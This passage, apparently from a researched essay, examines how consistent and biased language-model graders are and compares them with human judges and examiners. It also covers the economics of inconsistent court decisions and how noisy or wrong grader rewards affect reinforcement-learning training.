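Another way to reduce the noise is to set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable next word. In Yagubyan's tests, this cut the average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation can remain because tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers may change which word is most probable, and the text after that word may then change too.

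Switching off random sampling, the lowest temperature setting, barely changed the accuracy of the best grader in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). The study had three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) decide whether summaries contradicted their source articles. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad summaries, which equals (1 + *J*)/2. The best model, Qwen 3, averaged 79.4 percent in a single run, 79.2 percent with random sampling switched off, and 80.6 percent when it took the majority of three runs.

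Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling (setting the temperature to 0) hurts performance, but the evidence is weak because the loss for all three models was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Voting more clearly improved performance, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off sampling makes a grader repeat one verdict, whereas voting also cancels some of its random mistakes.

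In the same study, repeatability depended on the task. The study measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two runs and can treat a small difference in scores as less serious than a large one. An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the models checked summaries for contradictions, their agreement with themselves over three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot conversations in which the grader picks the better of two, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61 percent of the conversations.

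Newer models at temperature 0 are much more consistent on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues ran 17 graders three to five times each in early 2026 and found alphas from 0.89 to 0.99. The newer models probably account for part of the improvement and the temperature for much of the rest. Earlier studies they review found that graders give the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

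### Answer order

Research that began in 2023 found that early graders comparing two answers often favoured one because of its position. Swapping the answers changed 25 to 50 percent of verdicts, depending on the model.

The largest recent measurement is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They showed every pair of answers in both orders and defined position bias as how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer was from 0.5. A grader unaffected by order would score 0, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. On MT-Bench, the scores ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, a small model.

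Newer models and models from well-known developers do not always score low. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that Google released within weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 0.083, while its GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 0.045. But Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning so that all graders worked under similar conditions. The models might be less biased if they could reason first.

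A low average position bias can also hide sensitivity to order, because a grader may favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet it changed 18.1 percent of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Qwen 3 8B changed a similar share, 18.9 percent, with a position bias nearly ten times as large. Some of MiniMax's changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, since its verdicts were among the least repeatable in the study.

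Order matters more on difficult questions, at least for weaker graders. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in mathematics, coding and other subjects in which one answer is objectively better. The median position flip rate rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 13 to 38 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from just under 4 percent to about 2 percent. These two models also gave the most correct verdicts on JudgeBench, so they may have guessed less often.

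Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias in the study and were also the most repeatable, with test-retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988 on MT-Bench. A grader can be both biased and repeatable, because one that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict whenever it sees a pair in the same order.

Suppose a grader that always picks the first answer compares model X with model Y. If X's answer always comes first, X wins every comparison, which is pure bias. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide the order each time, the position bias becomes noise. X wins about half the comparisons, so neither model has an advantage, but every verdict is as random as the coin toss, and the flip rate over many repeats is close to 50 percent.

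Yagubyan randomised the order of each pair on every run, so part of the 13.6 percent average flip rate may be position bias. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50 percent on one pair. Yagubyan suggests that rounding and similar technical effects cause the remaining variation, but a perfectly repeatable grader that always chose the same position would also have a 50 percent flip rate.

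A better method is to grade each pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two results agree. The grader that always picks the first answer would then never produce a winner, which is the right result because its picks don't depend on the quality of the answers. This method requires twice as many gradings and leaves more pairs undecided.

A useless grader can look excellent if the answers always appear in the same order. RewardBench, another common test set, contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. One standard way of loading the data always puts the better answer first, so a grader that always picked the first answer would appear right 100 percent of the time. Its kappa would be 0, because the grader and the answer key would each use only one label and would agree just as often by chance. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers within pairs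 to avoid this.

### Wording of the instructions

Yagubyan wrote two sets of instructions with the same meaning. One told the grader it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and listed steps to follow. Both graders judged each of ten pairs of answers twenty times with each version. The majority verdict changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and pair, or 25 percent.

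The wording may not have caused all five changes. If a grader prefers one answer in 60 percent of runs, the other answer will still win a majority in about one of every eight sets of twenty votes, even when the instructions stay the same. Because the pairs were deliberately close, some majorities would have changed by chance. A firmer estimate would need more comparisons and a control in which the grader uses the same instructions for both sets of votes.

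Much smaller edits can also have an effect. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three altered versions of each set of instructions: one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms. Seven models graded the same material with each version at temperature 0.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an answer from the effect of the instructions:

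P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, and β_k is the quality at which the grader has a 50% chance of giving a score of *k* or more. The parameter α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets how steeply that chance rises with quality. Each version of the instructions has its own α and β values, but the same θ for a given answer. If a typo in the instructions makes the grader stricter, for example, the β values rise.

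For each version, Choi and colleagues then calculate how much quality varies among answers that received the same score. Their index is the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions, including the original, divided by that figure's average. They treat a value below 0.10 as consistent. The index does not count how many scores changed, and an edit that made the grader uniformly stricter might hardly affect it.

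Grades were most stable for summaries, with most values below 0.20, and least stable for computer-generated or edited images, with values from 0.16 to 1.32. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.07 and 0.25 on summaries but at least 1.00 on every image task, so a model can pass the test on one kind of material and fail badly on another. No model stayed below 0.10 on every criterion.

More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o graded how natural a conversation sounded, a fuller description of the criterion lowered its index from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking it to reason step by step lowered the index to 0.01. But the same request raised GPT-4o-mini's index from 0.21 to 0.47, so developers would have to test such a change on the model they plan to use.

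### Choice of grader

Switching to a different model is the closest equivalent to assigning a case to a different judge. Yagubyan's two graders had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 pairs (76 percent, kappa 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. Each verdict was already the majority of fifty votes, so repeated voting can't remove such differences.

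Models of very different ability disagree more. The graders that Norman and colleagues tested on JudgeBench gave the correct verdict in 64.5 to 96.4 percent of comparisons, so the best and worst graders must have disagreed on more than a quarter of them.

The same models score much more alike on MT-Bench. All 21 matched people's preferences in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, excluding those that people called a tie. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by kappa but twentieth on JudgeBench. A grader's score on a test of preferences is evidently a poor guide to how well it will recognise a correct answer.

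The percentages for MT-Bench also make the graders look better than they are. Their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement. Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer and tie) are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78.

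Ties probably account for most of the rest. Norman and colleagues left human ties out of raw agreement but appear to have included them in kappa. If chance agreement is one third, the highest kappa, 0.51, would mean the grader matched people on about 67 percent of all comparisons. A developer who reads that a grader agrees with people 85 percent of the time could easily miss how often it picks a winner when people called a tie.

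### People and models on the same cases

Several studies have given the same legal cases to people and to language models. The largest, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared about 50,000 decisions on short written cases by three models, laypeople, and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. The models were also more rigid than people, who balanced law and justice. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored whether the result was just, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law.

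Comparisons of this kind can be lopsided, because the decisions of a hundred judges on one case reflect level, pattern and occasion noise, while those of one model deciding it a hundred times can reflect only occasion noise. This is still the relevant comparison for an institution that plans to replace many people with a single model, since the replacement would remove the differences between adjudicators. It would also apply that model's errors to every case.

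*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

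That conclusion holds only if the judges' average is close to the right sentence. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model always gives 7. The model is 1 year from the judges' average of 6, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. If the right sentence is 3 years, the judges' mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 25) / 3, or 11.7, and the model's is 16, so the model is less accurate despite being closer to the average. The study does establish that the models were more consistent in these two cases.

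It is fairer to compare agreement among different models with agreement among different people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same fifteen essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's essay. The examiners' scores had an alpha of 0.36, while those of three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had an alpha of 0.77.

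Nearly all of this gap came from three essays on one question. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the issue. The grading rules give a correct conclusion 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but they do not cover this omission. One examiner gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave each one 6 to 8. Without these three essays, the examiners' alpha was 0.73 and the three models' alpha was 0.79.

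The models agreed on the disputed essays because hardly any of them took the strict view. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three essays an average score of at least 5. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. A developer looking only at the models' scores would have had little sign that the rule could be read in two ways. Three examiners are too few to show which reading most examiners would favour.

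The models' advantage over people also shrinks when a wider range of models is included. The 22 models that leaned towards the lenient reading had an alpha of only 0.56 over the fifteen essays. For the three leading models, removing the model answer lowered alpha from 0.77 to 0.47. Few real cases come with a model answer, so this lower figure may better reflect how consistent models would be in practice. All these figures are rough because there were so few essays. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

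People sometimes agree closely when they grade. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.97. Two small open-weight models gave the same score on all three runs for 97 and 92 percent of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. The answers came from a very weak model, which may have made it easy for people to agree on which ones were bad.

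The models' consistency on legal cases may also depend on keeping the wording of the question fixed. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 disputes over insurance policies. In one, a driver's policy covered car accessories, and a minor accident damaged the car's GPS navigation system. The researchers asked in nine different ways whether the insurance applied. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the driver was *not* covered, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement.

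All nine versions produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. This is a demanding standard, since a single different verdict fails it. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes. The 15 models included GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and none was designed to reason before answering. Several versions also used negation, which language models of this kind often handle badly. The results are therefore weak evidence of how current models read legal texts, but they show that a grader can look consistent until someone changes the form of the question.

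Six of the models hardly responded to the facts. On the plain yes-or-no question, each gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 disputes. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly repeatable, but it contradicts itself when asked first whether the driver is covered and then whether the driver is not covered.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a grader that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They tested whether seven graders could tell when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's style, while others changed its meaning enough to alter the correct verdict, as human annotators had confirmed. Chen and colleagues set each grader's verdict threshold so that it ignored at least 90 percent of the style edits. On average, the graders then kept the same verdict after 94.5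 percent of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. They were more likely to notice when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim sound more certain.

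## What inconsistent decisions cost a legal system

Punishment deters people only if they expect to do worse by breaking the law than by obeying it. Wrongful acquittals weaken that incentive because they make offences cheaper. Wrongful convictions weaken it too, because people who might be punished anyway have less to gain from obeying. The economist Ivan Png emphasised in 1986 that both kinds of error reduce deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, express the idea as a formula. A person who cares only about the average outcome will obey if:

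gain from the offence < (chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × sanction

The difference in brackets is the index *J*, calculated for a court instead of a grader. The incentive to obey is therefore *J* times the sanction.

Suppose the chance of punishment is 0.8 for the guilty and 0.1 for the innocent, and the sanction is 10. The law then deters offences with gains of up to 7. If the court becomes less accurate and the chances change to 0.7 and 0.2, the limit falls to 5. Raising the sanction to 14 restores the limit of 7, but an innocent person's expected punishment rises from the original 1 to 2.8. Innocent people often far outnumber offenders, so Polinsky and Shavell argue that sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine. Wrongful punishment can also discourage useful activities, such as driving, that expose people to it.

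Inconsistency matters in this model only if it affects who gets punished. If one judge gives 5 years and another gives 15, an offender who can't predict which judge they'll get expects 10 years, the same as if both judges gave 10.

Random errors are also easier to offset than persistent ones. Suppose everyone knows that the court always punishes 20 percent of people, guilty or not, never punishes another 30 percent, and judges the other half correctly. The average chance of punishment is still 0.7 for the guilty and 0.2 for the innocent, but half the population has no reason to obey. A higher sanction would not give them one. If the errors were random, it would strengthen everyone's incentive to obey.

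### Unclear standards

The formula assumes that people know what the law requires. Often they don't, because many laws set vague standards, such as "reasonable" care. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can make people too careful or not careful enough.

Suppose a driver must pay for accidents only if a court decides that the speed was unreasonable. The table compares three speeds, with all amounts in dollars. The best speed for society is 60 mph, because the driver's benefit exceeds the expected accident cost by the most at that speed. The last three columns show the driver's benefit minus expected damages in three cases. With a clear limit of 60, the driver pays only at 70. With modest doubt, the chances of having to pay at the three speeds are 5, 50 and 95 percent. With wide doubt, they are 45, 50 and 55 percent.

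| Speed | Benefit to driver | Expected accident cost | Clear limit | Modest doubt | Wide doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | 100 | 40 | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| 60 mph | 120 | 50 | 120 | 95 | 95 |
| 70 mph | 130 | 62 | 68 | 71 | 96 |

The driver chooses 60 under the clear limit, 50 under modest doubt and 70 under wide doubt. Under modest doubt, slowing from 60 to 50 nearly eliminates the risk of having to pay for an accident, so the driver goes more slowly than is best for society. Under wide doubt, slowing down hardly changes that risk, and the driver has a good chance of escaping payment at any speed. In both cases the court is equally likely to err in either direction, but the effects of its errors on behaviour don't cancel out.

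Calfee and Craswell express the balance between these incentives as a formula. At the socially best speed, the driver's net benefit from going slightly faster is:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

*F* is the chance that the court finds the speed unreasonable, *L* is the expected accident cost, and the primes mark how fast each rises with speed. The first term is the added accident cost that the driver expects not to pay. The second is the added risk of paying the whole cost. If the second term is larger, the driver goes too slowly.

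*Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) reprints simulations from a later article by the pair. The ideal level of behaviour is 500, higher numbers mean less care, and the court's standard is centred on 500. When the standard deviation is 1, people choose 497. They choose 407 when it is 100, which is far too careful, 500 when it is 400, and 626 when it is 1,000. Making a very vague law somewhat clearer can therefore move behaviour away from the ideal, as it does when the standard deviation falls from 400 to 100.

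Raskolnikov objects that the ideal is often unknown. In 2004 Congress penalised companies that moved abroad, often to cut their US taxes, unless they had "substantial business activities" in their new home country. No economic theory determines how much activity would be best. Regulators took ten years and three attempts to settle on a clear rule, which set the threshold at 25 percent of a company's employees, pay, assets and income.

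Raskolnikov therefore asks how likely people's choices are to be found lawful. In the same simulations, that chance rises from 45 percent at a standard deviation of 1,000 to 82 percent at 100 and almost 100 percent at 1. Clearer law has the same effect in most of the other simulations, and the only exceptions involve implausibly large uncertainty. The simulations assume that people calculate their best option, so they are not evidence of how people behave. But Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them.

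### The effect of a harsher judge on a defendant

Deterrence concerns people who have not yet broken the law, whereas Frankel's complaint was about defendants. Measuring the differences between judges' decisions cannot settle how much harm unequal treatment does in itself, because that is a moral question.

Researchers can measure the later effects of a harsher judge where courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose one judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants and another convicts 40 of 100 similar ones. If 5 more of the first judge's defendants later face new charges, the 20 additional convictions appear to be the cause, which would mean that a conviction raises the chance of new charges by an average of 25 percentage points. This estimate applies to the defendants affected by the inconsistency, those whom one judge would convict and the other would not.

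*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 183,381 felony cases in Virginia. Compared with a dismissal, a conviction without jail or prison time raised the chance of a new felony charge within seven years by about 24 percentage points. The rate without a conviction was about 49 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 43 points. One of the method's assumptions also failed a test, though an alternative method gave similar results. The increase may arise because a criminal record makes it harder to find work, or because it leads prosecutors and judges to treat a person more severely the next time.

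Incarceration reduced new charges by about 10 points in the first year compared with a conviction without incarceration, probably in part because people who are locked up have less opportunity to offend. The study found no evidence of an effect after that. It could not isolate the effect of long terms, such as five or ten years, although judges' sentences can differ by that much.

Other studies show that getting the harsher judge does not always worsen a defendant's future. Jordan, Karger and Neal (2025) studied 70,581 felony cases in Chicago and found that incarceration led to a large and lasting drop in reoffending among first offenders, but no lasting drop among repeat offenders. *The Impact of Incarceration on Employment, Earnings, and Tax Filing* (Garin, Koustas and colleagues, 2025) compared defendants in Ohio who had different judges, and defendants in North Carolina just above and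 below cut-offs in the sentencing guidelines. A one-year sentence reduced earnings over five years by 13 percent, or about $2,900, mostly because people couldn't work while in prison. After five years, there was no sign of lower earnings.

These studies measure how a conviction or sentence affects a person, not the total harm from inconsistency. If the two judges in the example each convicted 50 defendants, there would still be 100 convictions, and perhaps just as many new charges. Inconsistency changes who is harmed, but it would raise the total harm only if it shifted convictions to people whom a conviction harms more.

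### Settlements, appeals and choice of court

Most disputes end without a trial, but differences between judges can still affect them. The best evidence concerns bail. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants whose bail judges differed in how often they kept people in jail before trial. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, and it reduced formal employment. A defendant in jail has less bargaining power, so the choice of bail judge can affect whether the defendant is convicted, even when a different judge handles the plea.

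In civil cases, unpredictable judges could make settlements more or less common. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who dislike risk have a reason to settle. But unpredictability also makes it easier for the two sides to disagree about their chances, which can prevent a settlement. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If the plaintiff estimates the chance at 65 percent and the defendant estimates it at 35 percent, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay at most $45,000, so they go to trial and spend $20,000 between them.

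Inconsistency also makes appeals more attractive. If an appeal costs $15,000 and could win $100,000, it is worth bringing when the chance of a different result is 30 percent but not when it is 5 percent. For the same reason, a plaintiff who can choose between courts will spend money to find a favourable judge, and the opponent will spend money to prevent it. These examples show why inconsistency could be expensive, but they don't show how much it costs real courts.

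If inconsistency makes people suspect bad faith, as Doherty and colleagues suggest, they may also trust a court less and become less willing to accept its decisions. However, the Dow Chemical study concerned a labour dispute, not a court.

### Possible benefits of unpredictability

Some unpredictability might help deter crime. A person who dislikes risk would rather pay a guaranteed fine of $10,000 than face an even chance of paying $20,000 or nothing, so the gamble deters them more. With prison, the opposite may be true. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years may be the worst, because of the stigma and brutality of prison and because people care less about the distant future. Suppose the first year is as bad as three later ones. A guaranteed five-year term is then as bad as seven later years, while an even chance of ten years or no prison is, on average, only as bad as six. If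 offenders see prison this way, disagreement between judges about whether to imprison someone weakens deterrence.

Unpredictability can also be useful when people's circumstances differ. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that many people do exactly what a clear standard requires, even if more or less care would be better in their case. Random errors by courts remove the sharp cut-off, so people for whom care is burdensome take less of it. People may also guess what is "reasonable" from their own situation, which brings their behaviour closer to what suits them.

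Suppose a second driver is in a hurry and gets benefits of 100, 130 and 155 from the three speeds in the table, making 70 the best speed for that driver. With a clear limit of 60, both drivers choose 60, and their combined benefit minus accident costs is 150. With modest doubt, they choose 50 and 60, and the total falls to 140. With wide doubt, both choose 70, and the total rises to 161. If drivers had to pay for every accident they cause, whatever their speed, the first would choose 60 and the second 70, and the total would be 163. Where courts can measure harm, charging people for it therefore works better than relying on random errors. The argument is also weak for crimes such as robbery, where the law isn't trying to find the best amount for each person.

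Seana Shiffrin offered a different defence of vague standards, arguing that they encourage citizens to deliberate about what is right instead of just following instructions. Brian Sheppard replied in the Harvard Law Review that clear rules can sometimes encourage deliberation better, when they conflict with another norm.

The most persuasive defence of inconsistent decisions is that courts need flexibility to decide cases on their facts. A "reasonable speed" can depend on rain and traffic in a way that a fixed limit cannot. This flexibility justifies different outcomes when the weather differs, but not when only the judge does. However, making judges agree might require rules that ignore relevant facts, or more time and money for each case. Kaplow (2024) observes that spending a country's entire GDP to get closer to the truth in one lawsuit would destroy society. Some inconsistency is therefore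 worth tolerating, and how much depends on what removing it would require.

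## What an inconsistent grader does to training

Courts tolerate some inconsistency because removing all of it would take too many resources. AI developers have a further reason to tolerate it. Training uses many grades, and random errors in those grades can cancel out.

Suppose a grader makes resampled errors, failing 14 percent of good answers and passing 14 percent of bad ones, which is close to the average flip rate Yagubyan measured. If it grades one good answer and one bad one, there is a 2 percent chance that only the bad one passes and a 24 percent chance that both get the same verdict. If it grades 1,000 of each, about 860 good answers and 140 bad ones pass, each with a standard deviation of only about 11. Training changes the model slightly after each batch of grades, so what the model learns depends more on these totals than on any single verdict.

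### How errors weaken the training signal

As explained earlier, if a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0 in GRPO, the average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the grades. The size of this gap therefore depends on σ as well as on *J*. Let *G* be the share of good answers that pass, *B* the share of bad answers that pass, and *b* the share of all answers that are bad. The overall pass rate is:

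q = (1 − b) × G + b × B

The standard deviation is then σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the gap is:

gap = (G − B)/σ = J/σ

This is exact only for large groups, because the average and standard deviation of a small group vary by chance. Rad and colleagues use the gap to calculate how the share of bad answers changes during training:

change in b per step = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. Everything except *J* is positive, so bad answers become rarer if *J* is above 0 and more common if it is below 0. If *J* is 0, training favors neither good nor bad answers. The squared term makes learning slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, because there is then little to compare.

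A grader with 14 percent error each way has a *J* of 0.86 − 0.14, or 0.72. The table compares its gap with that of a perfect grader.

| Share of answers that are bad | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with 14% error each way | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.44 | 72% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.76 | 53% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.03 | 20% |

The same errors do more damage as the model improves. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks as bad answers become rare, and dividing by a small σ magnifies the few remaining contrasts between good and bad answers. An imperfect grader stops σ from shrinking because it keeps failing some good answers. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of steps, if the grader never fails a good answer, but only to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. With the imperfect grader,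 cutting the remaining bad answers to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many steps in total, instead of about three times as many.

A court that becomes less accurate can restore deterrence by raising the sanction, because the incentive to obey is *J* times the sanction. Larger rewards do not help in GRPO. If a pass earns 10 instead of 1, the difference between good and bad answers grows tenfold, but GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, which also grows tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. *Checking the Checkers* notes that methods that correct for known error rates have to adjust the advantages after this division, which would otherwise cancel the correction. A developer can train for longer instead. When half the answers are bad, training with the grader in the example takes about 1.4 times as many steps as training with a perfect one to make the same progress.

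### Training with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They tested whether each of the model's programs worked, then flipped some of the results at random before using them as rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt. The table shows the averages of five runs.

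| Bad answers passed | Good answers failed | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction close to where the theory predicts. Differences in σ may explain why the two graders with a *J* of 0.3 gave different results. Suppose 87 percent of answers to a question are bad, which is about the untrained model's average. The grader that fails 70 percent of good answers passes only 4 percent of all answers, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.55. The grader that passes 70 percent of bad answers passes 74 percent of all answers, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. Wrongful passes do more harm here because the few good answers get the same grade as many bad ones. By the same formula, wrongful fails would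 do more harm on questions that the model usually gets right.

Rad and colleagues conclude that when *J* is positive, noise only slows learning. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they stopped after two passes through the problems and the noisier runs had not caught up. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a noisier grader leads to a worse final result, because the rewards push the model less strongly and the penalty balances that push sooner.

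Other experiments give very different estimates of how much noise a model can tolerate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one Qwen model trained with 40 percent of rewards flipped scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30 percent, although *J* was still 0.4. In a third experiment, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the amount of noise.

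In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the rate and the structure of the noise separately. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to invert every test result for its group of 16 answers, turning passes into fails and fails into passes.

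The average score at two fixed points late in training was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result, 0.890, at every noise rate tested from 5 to 20 percent. At 30 percent it was 2.0 points lower. The intervals are wide, and at 20 percent noise the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The decline was clear at 40 percent and above. The best score during training averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.817 with 40 percent noise and 0.599 with 50 percent. Training with 50 percent noise still improved on the untrained model's 0.487, partly because Plesner and colleagues never inverted a separate penalty for answers that lacked a properly marked block of code.

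Simple algebra explains the tolerance. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20 percent noise, training gets 60 percent of the original signal on average, and at 40 percent noise it gets 20 percent. Inverting all the grades doesn't change their standard deviation, σ, so σ doesn't grow and reduce the signal further.

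Errors on individual answers seem to do more harm than errors on whole groups of answers. At a noise rate of 10 percent, the best score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted the results for whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted all the results for individual answers, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with whole-group inversions. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs.

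One likely reason is the effect on questions the model has already mastered. If all 16 answers are right, a perfect grader gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. Inverting the whole group keeps the rewards equal, so it does no harm. But if each answer separately has a 10 percent chance of being marked wrong, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one will be. If only one is, it gets an advantage of −3.9, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. A model grader whose verdicts vary from run to run makes errors on individual answers, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to its effect than the whole-group results.

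Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model graders of two sizes, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the model in training reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the best score was 0.704, and it fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the scores the grader gave kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90 percent of the correct results, but more of the small grader's passes were wrong. Each figure comes from one run, and each grader scored a different model in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Both graders ran at temperature 0, which makes a grader more likely to repeat its mistakes.

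### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key also causes repeated mistakes. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on wrong answers to maths problems came within 5 percentage points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had not recognised the same answer in a different format.

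Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones, and removed 16.4 percent of the data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10.0 percentage points lower when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. That was no better than when it was rewarded only for presenting its final answer in the right format.

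The researchers found a similar loss with real mistakes. They checked the human-written reference queries for 600 tasks that required turning a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original queries were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help.

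Part of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Plesner and colleagues comes from comparing different error rates. The mathematics figure of 8.5 to 10.0 points is for an answer key that is entirely wrong. With 10 percent of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points, close to what Plesner and colleagues found at low noise rates.

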